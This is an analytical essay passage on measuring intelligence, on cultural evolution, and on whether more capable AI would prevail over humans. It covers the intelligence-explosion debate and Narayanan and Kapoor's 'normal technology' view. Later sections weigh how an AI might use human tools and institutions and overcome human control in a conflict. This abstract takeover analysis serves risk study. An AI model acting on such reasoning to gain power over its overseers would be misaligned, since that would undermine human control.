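Here ν is the weight of the environment, γ is the weight of the goal g in that environment, and the sum includes only suitable periods T. For *efficient* pragmatic general intelligence, he divides each term by Q, the amount of computation the agent used.

If each environment has one goal and keeps its old weight, A scores 0.216/10 = 0.0216 and B scores 0.275/1,000 = 0.000275. On this measure, A is now 78 times as intelligent as B.

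This division has the strange consequence that the best strategy is to do almost nothing, as long as that uses little enough computation. An agent C that acts at random, scores 0.1 in every environment and uses only 0.01 units of computation would have a weighted sum of 0.041. Dividing by 0.01 gives about 4.1, nearly 190 times A's score. The division would make more sense if people could turn agents that use little computation into good ones by running many copies, but a hundred copies of A would use as much computation as B and might still all score 0.5 in the coin game.

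Goertzel also mentions treating success and resource use as separate objectives. One agent then beats another only if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. B gets a higher weighted sum than A but uses more computation, so neither beats the other. This avoids the absurd result for agent C, but it often leaves two agents unranked.

He also proposes a measure of *intellectual breadth*, the entropy of how an agent's success is spread across environments. The coin game, maze and market supply 58%, 29% and 13% of A's weighted score, while B gets 82% from the coin game, 18% from the maze and nothing from the market. The entropy is 1.36 bits for A and 0.68 for B, out of a maximum of 1.58 for three environments, so A is about twice as broad as B. An agent that did equally badly at everything would also count as broad. Goertzel doesn't think any single number can capture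 intelligence in general, and he treats achieving goals as only one aspect of it.

### Learning new skills

The AI researcher François Chollet objects to judging intelligence by skill at all. A chess program can improve because its designers give it more knowledge of chess or more practice, and neither makes it better at learning anything else. In 2019, Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. His formula averages over a chosen range of tasks, and each way of learning a task contributes in proportion to

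value of the skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

*Priors* are the information about the task that the system starts with, and *experience* is the relevant information it gets from practice. *Generalisation difficulty* is roughly the share of the solution that the training did not supply. Chollet measures all three relative to the length of the task's shortest solution.

Suppose that A and B both learn to score at least 0.4 in the maze, that the skill has a value of 1, and that the generalisation difficulty is 0.3 for both. A starts with little relevant knowledge (0.1) and needs a lot of experience (0.4). B's designers have given it much of the map (0.6), so it needs less experience (0.15). A scores 0.3/(0.1 + 0.4) = 0.6 and B scores 0.3/(0.6 + 0.15) = 0.4. If we ignored the priors, A would score 0.75 and B would score 2, because we would be counting the designers' knowledge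 as B's intelligence.

Gurevich (2024), in *On a measure of intelligence*, likes Chollet's definition but not its mathematics. Suppose the shortest solution to a task takes 100 bits and the part that training did not supply takes 1 bit, so the generalisation difficulty is 1/100. In a language where every program is a million bits longer, the same task has a difficulty of 1,000,001/1,000,100, which is almost the maximum of 1. Legg and Hutter's ranking would not change, because a million extra bits for every environment would shrink all the scores by the same factor. Gurevich adds that no program can approximate these shortest lengths to within a fixed error. He thinks Chollet's approach doesn't really depend on this mathematics, though.

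Chollet tests systems with the ARC puzzles, which give a few examples of a rule and ask the solver to apply it to a new case. The puzzles rely only on basic knowledge, such as what an object or a number is. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), the best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24% on the second version of the test, which people find easy. That score does not describe the systems of late 2026. The paper also warns that the test may measure aptitude for one kind of puzzle rather than intelligence. A survey, *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), found that systems with similar accuracy differed more than a thousandfold in efficiency, so the hundredfold gap between A and B is plausible.

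It isn't obvious that learning efficiently is what people mean by intelligence. When Gurevich asked the computer scientist Leslie Valiant about this, Valiant replied that Chollet has a model but should say what real-world phenomenon it corresponds to. In *On the Definition of Intelligence*, Ng (2025) separates how well a system performs from how efficiently it learned. Ng defines intelligence as the ability to take examples of a concept and produce new ones that a chosen set of judges cannot tell apart from the originals, beyond some tolerance. On this view, a language model that reliably solves one kind of problem is intelligent about that kind of problem, even if its developers have frozen it so that it can no longer learn. Ng treats what an agent can do now and how well it can adapt as two dimensions of intelligence. The outcome of a dispute that lasts a few days depends mostly on what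 each side can already do, but over ten years a fast learner has time to catch up.

### Hitting a small target

Yudkowsky's measure starts from what the agent wants. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, a blog post from 2008, he suggests ranking all the possible outcomes by the agent's preferences and counting how many are at least as good as the one it got. Then

optimisation power = log<sub>2</sub> (number of possible outcomes ÷ number at least as good)

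An agent that gets the best of 1,024 outcomes has exerted 10 bits of optimisation power, because 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a later review of such measures, gives the example of an agent that gets the second-best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight are at least that good, so the agent has exerted log<sub>2</sub>(8/2) = 2 bits.

To apply this to A and B, we need to know how rare their results were. Suppose that each environment has 1,024 equally likely outcomes:

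- In the coin game, 8 outcomes are at least as good as B's and 64 are at least as good as A's, so B gets 7 bits and A gets 4.
- In the maze, 64 are at least as good as A's and 128 are at least as good as B's, so A gets 4 bits and B gets 3.
- In the market, only A's own outcome is as good as A's, which gives A 10 bits. Every outcome is at least as good as B's, so B gets none.

A wins by 18 bits to 10. We can add the bits because the probability of doing this well by chance in all three environments is the product of the probabilities for each one. The result depends on these invented counts. If half of the outcomes in the coin game were worth 0.9, B's success there would add only 1 bit to its total.

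The measure also leaves out how much better one outcome is than another. Coming second out of three counts the same whether the second prize is almost as good as the first or barely better than the third. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries to fix this by including how much each outcome is worth. But with one of the measures it tries, adding a terrible outcome to the list can reduce an agent's score to almost nothing, even if that outcome could never happen.

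It is also hard to decide what would have happened anyway. A commenter on the same page points out that a taco is easy to get in Berkeley and hard to get in a desert. If half of the things a hungry person might do at random in Berkeley led to a taco, getting one there would take 1 bit. If only one in a million did in the desert, getting one there would take about 20 bits, even for the same person. But if someone in the desert found a button that delivered tacos, pressing it would take no more skill than pressing a lift button.

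Yudkowsky distinguishes intelligence from optimisation power. He defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", which means hitting small targets in many fields without using too many resources. According to a summary in *Seq Rerun Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization*, this is measured by dividing optimisation power by either the resources needed or the amount of optimisation that went into making the system. Dividing by the second accounts for Deep Blue, whose programmers did much of the work in advance. Dividing by the first, if A gets 18 bits from 30 units of computation and B gets 10 bits from 3,000, A is 180 times as efficient.

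Dividing bits by resources creates a new problem, because bits are logarithms. An agent that tries things at random needs about a thousand attempts to hit a 10-bit target and about a million to hit a 20-bit target. It therefore gets about 0.01 bits per attempt on the easier target and 0.00002 on the harder one, so the same random method looks 500 times less intelligent when the target is harder.

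Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) describe intelligence as the capacity to predict and steer the world, but they give no formula for it. In *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, they argue that a precise definition is unnecessary, because people made fire long before they understood combustion, and a forest fire burns people whether or not they understand it. This is a fair point about danger, but it gives no way to rank A and B. Someone can also predict an event without being able to steer it, as when a weather forecaster knows exactly when a storm will arrive but can't do anything about it.

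### Intelligence and competence

None of these formulas includes the creation of explanations, which is what Deutsch thinks matters. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence I* (Thomas, 2025) builds on Deutsch and Popper and defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system creates explanatory knowledge. Thomas calls the ability to *use* such knowledge to solve problems *competence*. Natural selection has no intelligence in this sense, because the knowledge it puts into genes isn't explanatory. Thomas concludes that many modern AI systems have "high competence but low intelligence", since they take in vast amounts of explanatory knowledge that people created.

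Thomas suggests three ways to measure intelligence. The simplest is the *explanatory creation rate*:

ECR = (1 ÷ cost) × Σ (total severity of the tests that a new explanation has survived)

Severity runs from 0 to 1 for each test. An explanation counts only if it changes what the system predicts will happen when somebody intervenes. For example, a falling barometer is a sign of a storm, but pushing the needle down will not cause one. Someone who understands air pressure would know that, but someone who has only watched barometers might not.

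Suppose that A, while trading in the market, works out that shortages raise prices. It can now say what would happen if someone hoarded grain, and this explanation survives tests with severities of 0.8 and 0.6. A also notices that prices rise on Fridays. That prediction passes a test too, but it doesn't count because A doesn't know why it is true or what would change it. A's explanatory creation rate is (0.8 + 0.6)/10 = 0.14. B plays the coin game using a theory of coins that its designers gave it. It scores 0.9 but explains nothing new, so its rate is 0. By this measure B has no intelligence, although it is more competent than A at the coin game.

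The other two measures also divide by the resources used. One counts the "what if" questions a system has become able to answer, if new interventions confirm the answers. A climate model, for example, might become able to answer more of these questions when its makers add clouds to it. The other measure counts changes to an explanation, and gives them credit for lasting and for passing tests that could have refuted them.

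These measures fit well with Deutsch's belief that the capacity to explain is all or nothing. Thomas agrees that any two AGIs could in principle recreate each other's explanations, but adds that they need not be equally efficient at it. Two universal explainers could still differ greatly in intelligence.

Counting explanations is hard, however. If A divided its theory of prices into ten separate claims and tested each one, its score could rise tenfold without A understanding anything more. Someone also has to decide how severe each test was. And prehistoric people would get a very low score if, as Deutsch believes, they hardly ever used their creativity to innovate, although Thomas says they certainly had general intelligence.

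In a conflict, competence can matter more than intelligence in Thomas's sense. An army that steals a missile design needs to know how to build and aim the missile, but would gain nothing from having invented it. Creating explanations becomes an advantage when the conflict lasts long enough for new inventions, or when the other side does something that nobody has seen before.

### Whether all minds fit on one scale

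All of these formulas can give an agent a single score. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that any such score is arbitrary. They also define intelligence by the achievement of goals, but they hold that there is no correct way to weigh the huge number of possible goals and environments against each other. If Model X gives a machine an intelligence of 3.56, they write, there will always be a Model Y that is about as plausible and gives a very different result.

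The two agents show how this happens. Whatever weights we choose, B beats A on the weighted sum only if

0.4 × weight of coin game > 0.1 × weight of maze + 0.9 × weight of market

Legg and Hutter's weights satisfy this condition and equal weights do not. Nothing about A or B determines which weights are right.

There is some evidence that intelligence in people is a single thing that shows up in every task, in which case the weights wouldn't matter much. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the common factor *g*. Gurevich cites a psychologist who considers this the most replicated finding in the field. But a correlation among humans is little evidence that the same abilities go together in machines. Chilson and Schwitzgebel make a similar point about language models, which can beat the average person on IQ tests without having the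 other abilities that usually go with a high score.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human thinking *familiar intelligence* and expect AI to have *strange intelligence*, which combines superhuman abilities with mistakes that hardly any human would make. An image classifier, for example, might confuse a strawberry with a toy poodle. They cite experiments from 2019 in which classifiers that seemed to make absurd errors were responding consistently to real features of the images that people cannot see. Critics often take such mistakes as proof that a system understands nothing, but nobody concludes that humans lack general intelligence because they fall for optical illusions. Animals are strange in this sense too. Ng cites pigeons that learned within 15–30 days to identify cancer in slides of breast tissue with up to 95% accuracy.

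Chilson and Schwitzgebel also think it is unfair to judge other minds by how well they perform in environments that suit humans. Most human plans would fail at once in the deep sea or in interstellar space, and humans cannot detect electrical fields in the water. They conclude that a single odd failure or excellent result doesn't show whether a machine has general intelligence.

This is a convincing argument against precise scores, but it doesn't rule out superiority. If an agent D scored 0.95 in the coin game, the maze and the market, it would beat both A and B however the tasks were weighted. People who disagree about how to compare a pigeon with a chess program can still agree that either is less capable than a system that beats it at everything. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that such a system is likely, and expect humans to stay ahead at some things for as long as human and artificial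 minds work differently. That prediction about engineering doesn't follow from the fact that intelligence has many dimensions. It would also be little comfort if the things humans still did better had no bearing on who controls food, energy or weapons.

### Who would prevail in a conflict

None of these measures was designed to predict who would win a conflict. Legg and Hutter's sum includes environments with opponents, since a program can simulate an opponent. But simulating a clever opponent takes a long program, so these environments have tiny weights. An agent could score well on thousands of simple puzzles, and so get a good total, yet lose whenever it faced an opponent.

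A conflict also takes place in particular circumstances, and each side will try to choose them. B should win at the coin game and A should win in the market, so A should try to move the dispute to the market, where B scores 0. One serious weakness may therefore matter more than a good average. Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right that a bizarre mistake doesn't prove a machine unintelligent, but an opponent who can make the machine repeat the mistake can exploit it.

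Goertzel's pragmatic general intelligence, without the division by computation, is the best fit among the formulas. Its users can give most of the weight to the places where the conflict might happen, the two sides' actual goals and the time they have to achieve them. "Prediction and steering" expresses the same idea in words, because the winner is whoever steers events towards the outcome it prefers. Goertzel's formula has the advantage that its users must specify which events they mean, and by when.

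Dividing scores by computation would be misleading here, because using less computation doesn't in itself win a war. The amount of computation required matters when one side doesn't have enough. Suppose that A and B compete in the coin game and each can use up to 500 units of computation. B needs 1,000 units to play, so A wins with a score of 0.5. If both limits double, B can play and wins by 0.9 to 0.5, although neither agent's intelligence has changed.

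None of the formulas includes the agent's budget. Goertzel's Q is the computation that an agent uses, which may be much less than it owns. Researchers have a good reason for leaving ownership out, since they want to compare minds, and a plumber who wins a million pounds in the lottery can do far more than before but is no cleverer. The computer scientist John McCarthy made this distinction explicit when he defined intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world", a definition included in Legg and Hutter's collection.

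A reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* asked what distinguishes optimisation power from wealth and power, which also help people achieve otherwise unlikely outcomes. Another replied that wealth is a way of outsourcing intelligence, since you can buy a phone designed by clever engineers instead of designing one yourself. Both points are valid, because money can buy the results of other people's thinking, which increases the buyer's effective intelligence without improving the buyer's own mind.

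An online post, *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, argues that games such as Go and Diplomacy mislead people about power because they isolate strategic reasoning. The post claims that power in the real world comes more from having the authority and trust to get many people to cooperate. For example, a president can give orders because hundreds of millions of people regard the government as legitimate, and would lose that power on leaving office even though their brain hadn't changed.

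Resources and intelligence are not completely separate, because an agent can use one to get the other. If A could spend its market profits on more computation, it might start poor and still end up with a larger budget than B. A would score higher on Legg and Hutter's measure for doing this in any environment where the extra computation led to more reward. How much the starting budgets matter therefore depends partly on how long the conflict lasts. A much richer agent could easily win a week-long dispute, but over thirty years a poorer and more capable rival might overtake it.

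## How much ability comes from culture, tools and institutions

Much of ordinary human ability may come from inherited tools and knowledge, which let people do more without making them more intelligent. A surgeon uses steel, anaesthetics and the germ theory of disease without having invented any of them. Some anthropologists think humans came to dominate the planet mainly through what they learn from each other, and that a human brain on its own achieves surprisingly little. If so, comparing one human brain with one machine leaves out most of what gave humans their advantage over gorillas.

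The anthropologist Joseph Henrich is a leading defender of this view. His *How Culture Made Us Uniquely Human* (2023) describes 27 Americans who set out in 1854 to find a canal route across Panama. They were experienced frontiersmen, but they ignored the advice of the local Cuna people and soon ran out of food. When their fishhook broke, they couldn't make another, and they failed to make the spears and canoes that the Cuna used every day. They poisoned themselves with plants and a toad. They tried to signal to each other with gunshots, which the forest muffled, while the Cuna used low-pitched drums. Six died before a British party with Cuna guides and canoes rescued the rest.

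These men had large brains, a language and a strong motive to think hard, but they lacked what the Cuna had learned from their parents. Henrich calls the process that produces such knowledge *cumulative culture*. Each generation learns from the last, changes a few things by luck or effort, keeps what seems to work and passes on a little more than it received. Eventually people have tools and habits that nobody could have worked out in a lifetime. Henrich calls a population a "collective brain", which accumulates knowledge faster if it has more people and more contact between them.

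He also thinks that understanding often comes after an invention. Engineers built steam engines first, and physicists then learned about heat from them. People can also follow a useful practice without ever having an explanation for it. Traditional cooks in the Americas added wood ash to their maize, which releases a vitamin and prevents the disease pellagra. When researchers asked why, the cooks said it was just their custom.

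### Apes and two-year-olds

If humans simply had more general mental ability than apes, small children should beat apes at every kind of task. Herrmann, Call and colleagues tested this in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007) by giving the same set of tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half, each of whom spent three to five hours on them.

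Some tasks were about the physical world, such as keeping track of a hidden reward when it moved, judging which of two amounts was larger or using a stick to reach something. Others were social, such as solving a problem after watching someone else do it, following a person's gaze or working out what someone was trying and failing to do. The children and the chimpanzees both got about 68% of the physical trials right, and the orangutans got 59%. On the social tasks, the children got 74% right and the apes only 33–36%. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that children start with a special talent for learning from other people, which later gives them most of their other abilities.

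The averages leave out differences between tasks. The chimpanzees were better at using the stick, but the children did better on the three tasks that required judging causes before touching anything, such as working out from a noise where a reward was. The children may also have found it easier to read the experimenter, a member of their own species, although the apes had grown up in close contact with people. And the chimpanzees were ten years old on average, while the children still had most of their development to come. So the results show that small children can be far ahead socially without being far ahead in general, but not that adults reason about the physical world no better than chimpanzees, or that adults owe the whole difference to culture.

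### A wheel that improved while its makers did not

Derex (2022), in *Human cumulative culture and the exploitation of natural phenomena*, discusses an experiment that he and three colleagues ran to test whether a tool can improve without anyone understanding it better. French students tried to make a wheel roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible. Each of the wheel's four spokes carried a weight that could sit in any of 12 positions, giving 12<sup>4</sup> = 20,736 possible wheels.

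There were 14 chains of five students, and each student had five tries. The experimenters then showed the student ten pairs of wheels and asked which wheel in each pair would be faster, or whether they would be equally fast. The next student in the chain saw the previous student's final two wheels and their speeds, and carried on from there.

| | First student | Fifth student |
|---|---|---|
| Average speed of the last wheel | 123.6 metres an hour | 145.7 metres an hour |
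| Average score on the ten questions | 4.6 | 4.5 |

The fastest possible wheel would have gone at about 154 metres an hour, so the chains closed roughly 70% of the gap. But the fifth student in each chain understood the wheel no better than the first. Guessing every answer on the test of understanding would have scored about 3.3.

In another 14 chains, students could also pass on a short written theory, but their wheels improved no faster. Two factors affect a wheel's speed. A wheel with its weights near the axle is easier to spin, and a wheel with more weight at the top and on the right gets off to a better start. Most students noticed one factor or neither, and only 6 of the 56 who inherited a theory got one that covered both. Students who inherited a theory about one factor understood that factor better and the other worse, apparently because they tried only wheels that fit the theory.

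This is good evidence that people can improve a technology without explaining it. But the students did have some understanding of the wheel, though it was poor. Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It* quotes Olivier Morin, a researcher not involved in the study, who points out that "learners do not tinker at random". The students avoided changes that would have made the wheel worse in both respects.

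The task was also small enough for trial and error to work well. A chain made 25 wheels, and the best of 25 wheels chosen at random would, on average, be faster than about 96% of all possible wheels. If only one design in a billion worked at all, 25 tries would almost certainly find nothing, and the next student would have no small improvements to build on.

### What Hadza bow makers know

A bow is much harder to design than this wheel, and people's lives have depended on it. Jacob Harris, Robert Boyd and Brian Wood studied the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in northern Tanzania. More than 95% of Hadza men own a bow, and boys as young as three start trying to make one. According to ASU News' *Researchers take aim at the evolution of traditional technologies* (2021), Harris and Wood interviewed 64 skilled bow makers, aged 15 to 77, from five camps. They asked how small changes to a bow would affect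 the arrow's speed or the noise. One change was a stronger pull, which makes the arrow faster. Another was a larger gap between the string and the inside of the bow, which usually makes the arrow slower because the string pushes it over a shorter distance.

The bow makers understood some of these effects but not others. Older men knew no more than younger ones, and no small group of experts seemed to understand far more than everyone else. Some features of their bows seemed to follow custom rather than a wish for better performance. Harris told ASU News that complete causal understanding is unnecessary, but that some key parts of the technology did seem to depend on causal knowledge.

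The Hadza study is more realistic than the wheel experiment, but it tested people who already had a good bow to copy. Whoever made the first bow had nothing to copy, and may have needed to understand something that later makers didn't. Similarly, a driver can get to work without knowing what a piston does, but this doesn't show that the inventors of the engine didn't know.

Some archaeologists think the first bow makers must have understood how their weapons worked. *Causal Cognition, Force Dynamics and Early Hunting Technologies* argues that bow hunting, which may be up to 70,000 years old, requires understanding that a bent branch stores energy that can launch an arrow. In The Past's *Technological evolution*, which covers a January 2026 finding about early poisoned arrows in southern Africa, the archaeologist Anders Högberg says that using bows and poison takes "planning, patience and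 an understanding of cause and effect".

That seems likely, but we can't infer it from the arrows alone. A hunter has to know that poison weakens an animal, but doesn't have to know how it does so. Given the wheel and the Hadza bows, we can't safely assume that the maker of a clever tool understood everything that makes it work.

### Better spears and new principles

Derex himself doesn't think the wheel experiment captures how human technology grew. He distinguishes improving a tool that uses a fixed set of natural effects from introducing a new effect. Chimpanzees sometimes bite the ends of branches to make crude spears. They might slowly learn to bite better, but biting crushes the fibres, which limits how sharp the spear can get. To improve the spear further, they would need a new effect, such as the ability of a sharp stone to cut wood, and later the ability of fire to harden it. Each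 new effect allows another round of small improvements.

Improvement within a fixed set of effects needs so little intelligence that homing pigeons can do it. In one experiment, pairs of pigeons repeatedly flew the same journey, and the researchers kept replacing the more experienced bird with a new one. The routes got shorter over these "generations" until there was little left to improve. Similarly, over several centuries, the sound holes of violins changed from circles to the modern f-shape, which doubled how efficiently air resonated through them. The rate of change was consistent with makers copying each other with small errors and people keeping the instruments that sounded better.

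New effects can also turn up by luck. A chimpanzee playing with stones may happen to crack a nut, get an immediate reward and do it again. But many effects are useless until someone combines them with others. The ancient Greeks knew that rubbed amber attracts light objects, but electricity remained a curiosity for many centuries. Bending a stick and letting it spring back brings no reward by itself. Derex argues that the chance of someone making a bow by accident is effectively zero, since someone who doesn't know what a bow is for has no reason to go to the trouble of making one. He thinks people who combine such effects probably need to reason about causes and imagine a benefit they don't yet have.

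On this view, explanation is needed for the steps that trial and error can't reach because the intermediate stages bring no benefit, which fits Deutsch's account. Much of Henrich's account also holds, because once someone has taken such a step, people with only a partial understanding can make the result far better.

### Whether copying already takes explanation

Deutsch also gives culture a large role, but he thinks culture depends on explanation from the start. Learners have to guess what each action is for, as in his fire-making example. A child who watches an adult light a fire also sees the adult scratch an ear and chase off a fly, and has to leave those actions out when copying. Deutsch says that apes can copy simple actions with inborn tricks, but that these fail for complicated behaviour.

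The ape experiment fits this account quite well. The social tasks on which children did much better included working out what another person intended, which Deutsch would count as guessing an explanation. The Hadza study is also compatible with this account. A boy who knows that the string is there to launch the arrow has explained its purpose, even if he is wrong about what happens when the string sits further from the bow.

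The wood ash is harder for Deutsch to explain, because the cooks copied that step faithfully for generations while thinking it did nothing. Psychologists have also found that children often copy steps that don't affect the result, a habit called overimitation. Deutsch could reply that the cooks did have an explanation, that this is how decent people cook, but by his own standard it is a bad one because it would explain copying any step. More plausibly, people need to understand *most* of a complicated procedure to copy it, and can take the rest on trust.

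### Why so little changed in prehistory

Deutsch's theory also has to explain why people made almost no progress for hundreds of thousands of years. If they already had the full capacity to create explanations, it's odd that they created so few.

Deutsch's answer is that their societies kept them from innovating. If people had used their creativity to innovate even occasionally, he argues, each innovation would have made others possible and progress would have sped up. But a typical person saw no improvement in a lifetime, so natural selection could not have favoured brains for their ability to innovate. It favoured brains that could preserve what the group already knew. The customs that lasted longest were those people passed on unchanged, which required stopping anyone from altering them. Elders trained children to dread anything new by the time they grew up. Deutsch thinks this oppression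 must have been more thorough than any in recorded history, since even societies that burned heretics did not stop innovation so completely.

But his main evidence for the oppression is the lack of progress it is supposed to explain, and other causes could have had the same effect. Small groups, for instance, easily lose what they know. Suppose three people in a band know how to make glue, and each has a 20% chance of failing to pass the skill on. The chance that all three fail is 0.2<sup>3</sup> = 0.8% per generation, which adds up to a 55% chance that the band loses the skill within 100 generations. If ten people know the skill, the chance over the same period is about one in 100,000.

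Deutsch replies that population has never been the biggest factor, citing ancient Athens, which achieved far more than the rest of the world with far fewer people. But Henrich's collective brain depends on contact between people as well as their number, and Athens was a busy port with plenty of contact with other peoples.

Derex mentions another possibility, based on some recent models in which long periods of stasis and sudden bursts of invention appear without any change in population or in how people treat each other. Discoveries depend on earlier ones, and a few, such as fire, lead to many more. A society that hasn't yet made one of these can be stuck for a long time even if nobody is holding it back.

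People can also discourage new ideas without meaning to. The students who inherited a theory of the wheel explored fewer designs, though nobody had threatened them. Traditional societies don't always resist change, however. *Rapid adoption of bow technology across western North America ∼1,400 years ago* describes people who quickly replaced the spear-thrower with a better weapon, the bow. But they did so long after the period Deutsch has in mind, and adopting an invention is easier than making one.

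Whatever caused the stasis, Deutsch says that these people's crude, error-filled knowledge was still good enough to make them the top predator. This is important for competition between minds because, on his account, humans defeated every other large animal before they had begun to create new explanations at any noticeable rate. To do that, they had to be able to understand one another but didn't need to be making progress.

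He also argues that the more narrowly a creative mind is confined, the worse it becomes at dealing with unexpected difficulties, so an artificial person obsessed with one goal would be less dangerous than people fear. Prehistory gives this only limited support, because people whose minds were confined in this way could still hunt mammoths successfully.

### Chollet on the brain in a jar

Chollet, whose measure of intelligence rewards efficient learning, used the importance of culture in 2017 to argue against an *intelligence explosion*. In that scenario, an AI slightly better than humans at designing AI builds a better one, which builds a better one still, and AIs soon far surpass humans. Yudkowsky answered him passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

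Chollet mainly argues that a brain can't do much without a suitable body, upbringing and society. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days. A clever person born 10,000 years ago would have had no books and few problems to practise on. Children who grow up without human company don't develop normal human intelligence. He concludes that most human intelligence is outside the brain, in things such as language, books, mathematics and computers, so improving one brain would make little difference.

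Yudkowsky accepts most of the facts but not the conclusion. Chimpanzees depend on their surroundings too, and this didn't stop humans from becoming far more capable than chimpanzees. He suggests that human brains rely on culture because they evolved with it always present and never needed to manage without it. As for the octopus, people at a console could probably learn to control an octopus-like robot, just as they learned to fly aeroplanes.

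His favourite counterexample is AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo. Humans built up their knowledge of Go over many generations, and no single person could have reinvented it. AlphaGo Zero started with no human games, played against itself for three days and became far better than any human. It did this without the culture that people need to play Go well.

This shows that a machine can sometimes do without a culture. But AlphaGo Zero had the exact rules of the game, so it could play against itself millions of times and always find out who had won. The explorers in Panama could not have learned which toads were poisonous this way. The same approach should work where a machine can check its own answers quickly, as it can with a mathematical proof, but not where it has to wait for real-world results.

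The larger problem for Chollet is that if most human intelligence is in books and on the internet, a machine that can read them gets most of it too. Yudkowsky adds that people must teach each child from the beginning, while a machine's knowledge can be copied. Henrich's evidence is a good reason to doubt that an isolated machine would get very far, but it is much less reassuring about one that has absorbed what everyone else has written. In 2017 Chollet also described AI as confined to extremely narrow tasks, which was fair then but isn't true of today's language models.

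### Geniuses, crowds and waiting

Chollet also argued that if better brains gave people much more power, those with the highest IQs would take over the world, and they don't. Yudkowsky replies that human brains are all "the same make and model of car", with slightly different ornaments. The smartest chimpanzee can't build a rocket, but that doesn't mean no human can. Yudkowsky is right that differences among people tell us little about what a very different brain could do, though they also give no reason to think it could do a lot.

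They also disagreed about crowds. Chollet thought that only a whole civilisation could build a superhuman AI, and that this AI, like any of us, could not build a better one by itself. Yudkowsky mentioned a chess game that Kasparov won against thousands of people, who discussed their moves online under the guidance of four chess masters. He argued that people combine their thoughts badly because speech is so slow, so one better mind may beat many worse ones.

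Chess suits this argument because a single person can take in the whole position, but some other work has to be divided among many specialists. Derex cites a study of Hollywood films in which the average crew grew from about 8 people in the 1910s to about 604 in the 2000s, and the number of different jobs from about 7 to 283. No genius could replace that crew, because no one can learn 283 jobs and do them all at once. A machine that could learn every job and run many copies of itself might be able to, because the copies could divide the work as a crew does.

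Chollet's last argument is that when one part of a system improves, another part soon becomes the bottleneck. Yudkowsky imagines AI researchers whose brains run 1,000 times as fast but who can't do new experiments in physics or biology. He guesses that their progress might be 50 times as fast rather than 1,000, because they would still have to wait for their computers.

The speedup depends almost entirely on how much of the work is waiting. Suppose a project takes 100 weeks, 20 of which are spent waiting for experiments. Making the thinking 1,000 times faster cuts the other 80 weeks to about 0.08, but the project still takes about 20 weeks, so it is only five times as fast. To get Yudkowsky's factor of 50, the waiting could take up no more than about two of the original 100 weeks.

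Yudkowsky expects clever agents to find ways around their bottlenecks, for instance by choosing smaller experiments. Chollet expects new bottlenecks to replace the old ones. Both have happened many times in the history of technology, and a general argument about intelligence can't settle the disagreement. But even a fivefold speed-up would be a serious advantage over a rival without it.

### Power in place of intelligence

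In April 2025 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published the essay *AI as Normal Technology* with the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world but remained tools. They object to treating AI as "akin to a separate species" and believe people can stay in control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

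Narayanan and Kapoor base their argument on power, the ability to change one's surroundings, rather than on intelligence. Humans today have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but vastly more power because of technology. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore think an AI should be compared with people who use AI themselves, and that comparing it with a person who has no tools is misleading. They also distinguish a system's capability from its power. A program might be excellent at trading shares, for example, but it can't lose anyone's savings until someone gives it access to an account.

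They expect institutions to slow things down too. Inventing a method, building a useful product and getting people to change how they work are separate stages, and they argue that the last can take decades where mistakes are dangerous. They also warn that a model's exam results are weak evidence of how useful it will be in a job.

Comparing AI with people who use AI is fairer than comparing it with unaided people, but people who use AI do better than the AI alone only if they add something. A lawyer who knows the client may improve on an AI's draft. But a grandmaster who overrules a chess program much stronger than any human will usually choose a worse move, so the team does best when the human does nothing. The person also needs time to use the AI, and the AI must serve the person's goals, since a general would not benefit from an AI adviser that served the enemy.

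The history of tools also offers limited reassurance about AI. Gorillas couldn't take over human technology because they couldn't learn to use it, but an AI that can write programs, read manuals and send emails can use much of what humans have built. If power comes mainly from tools and institutions, humans' advantage over such an AI depends on controlling access to them.

*Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer?*, a post on the EA Forum, makes a related objection. When machines replaced muscles during the Industrial Revolution, people could switch to work that needed brains. The post asks what they will switch to when machines replace brains. It interprets Narayanan as expecting that AI will one day make most of the decisions of an executive such as Apple's Tim Cook. Narayanan could answer that the executive would still set the aims and could resume making the decisions. The executive would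 then still have control, but might find it hard to exercise in a crisis after years of not making those decisions.

oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply from 2026, objects to a step in the reasoning. AI may well affect the world gradually, at least at first, but this doesn't show that it is the same sort of thing as earlier technologies. That is correct as a matter of logic, since a gradual change can still end somewhere entirely new. In Nonzero's *AI and the Noosphere, Part II*, the writer accepts Narayanan's point that AI has roots going back to the control of fire, but takes this as a sign of how momentous the present is. Fire, after all, was not a normal technology for the other animals.

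The dispute has since moved towards policy. *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, May 2026) described the fundamental question as whether AI is normal. In the same month, Narayanan and Kapoor published *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, which answers a critic who agrees that AI's economic effects look normal so far, but thinks its risks do not. The critic points to cyberattacks and biological weapons, and argues that restrictions on what companies may release would be justified because AI develops new abilities unexpectedly. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make society more resilient, though they admit that governments have been reluctant to pay for this.

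Their preference follows from the idea that power depends on surroundings. If an attacker's success depends on weak defences as much as on the attacker's intelligence, people can reduce the danger by repairing the defences, without changing the AI. A hospital that keeps good backups, for example, has less to fear from a program that can break into its computers, whether or not anyone knows how intelligent the program is. But this works only where repairs keep up with attacks, and a hospital can take years to replace a computer system.

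## What AI systems have discovered so far, and what that shows

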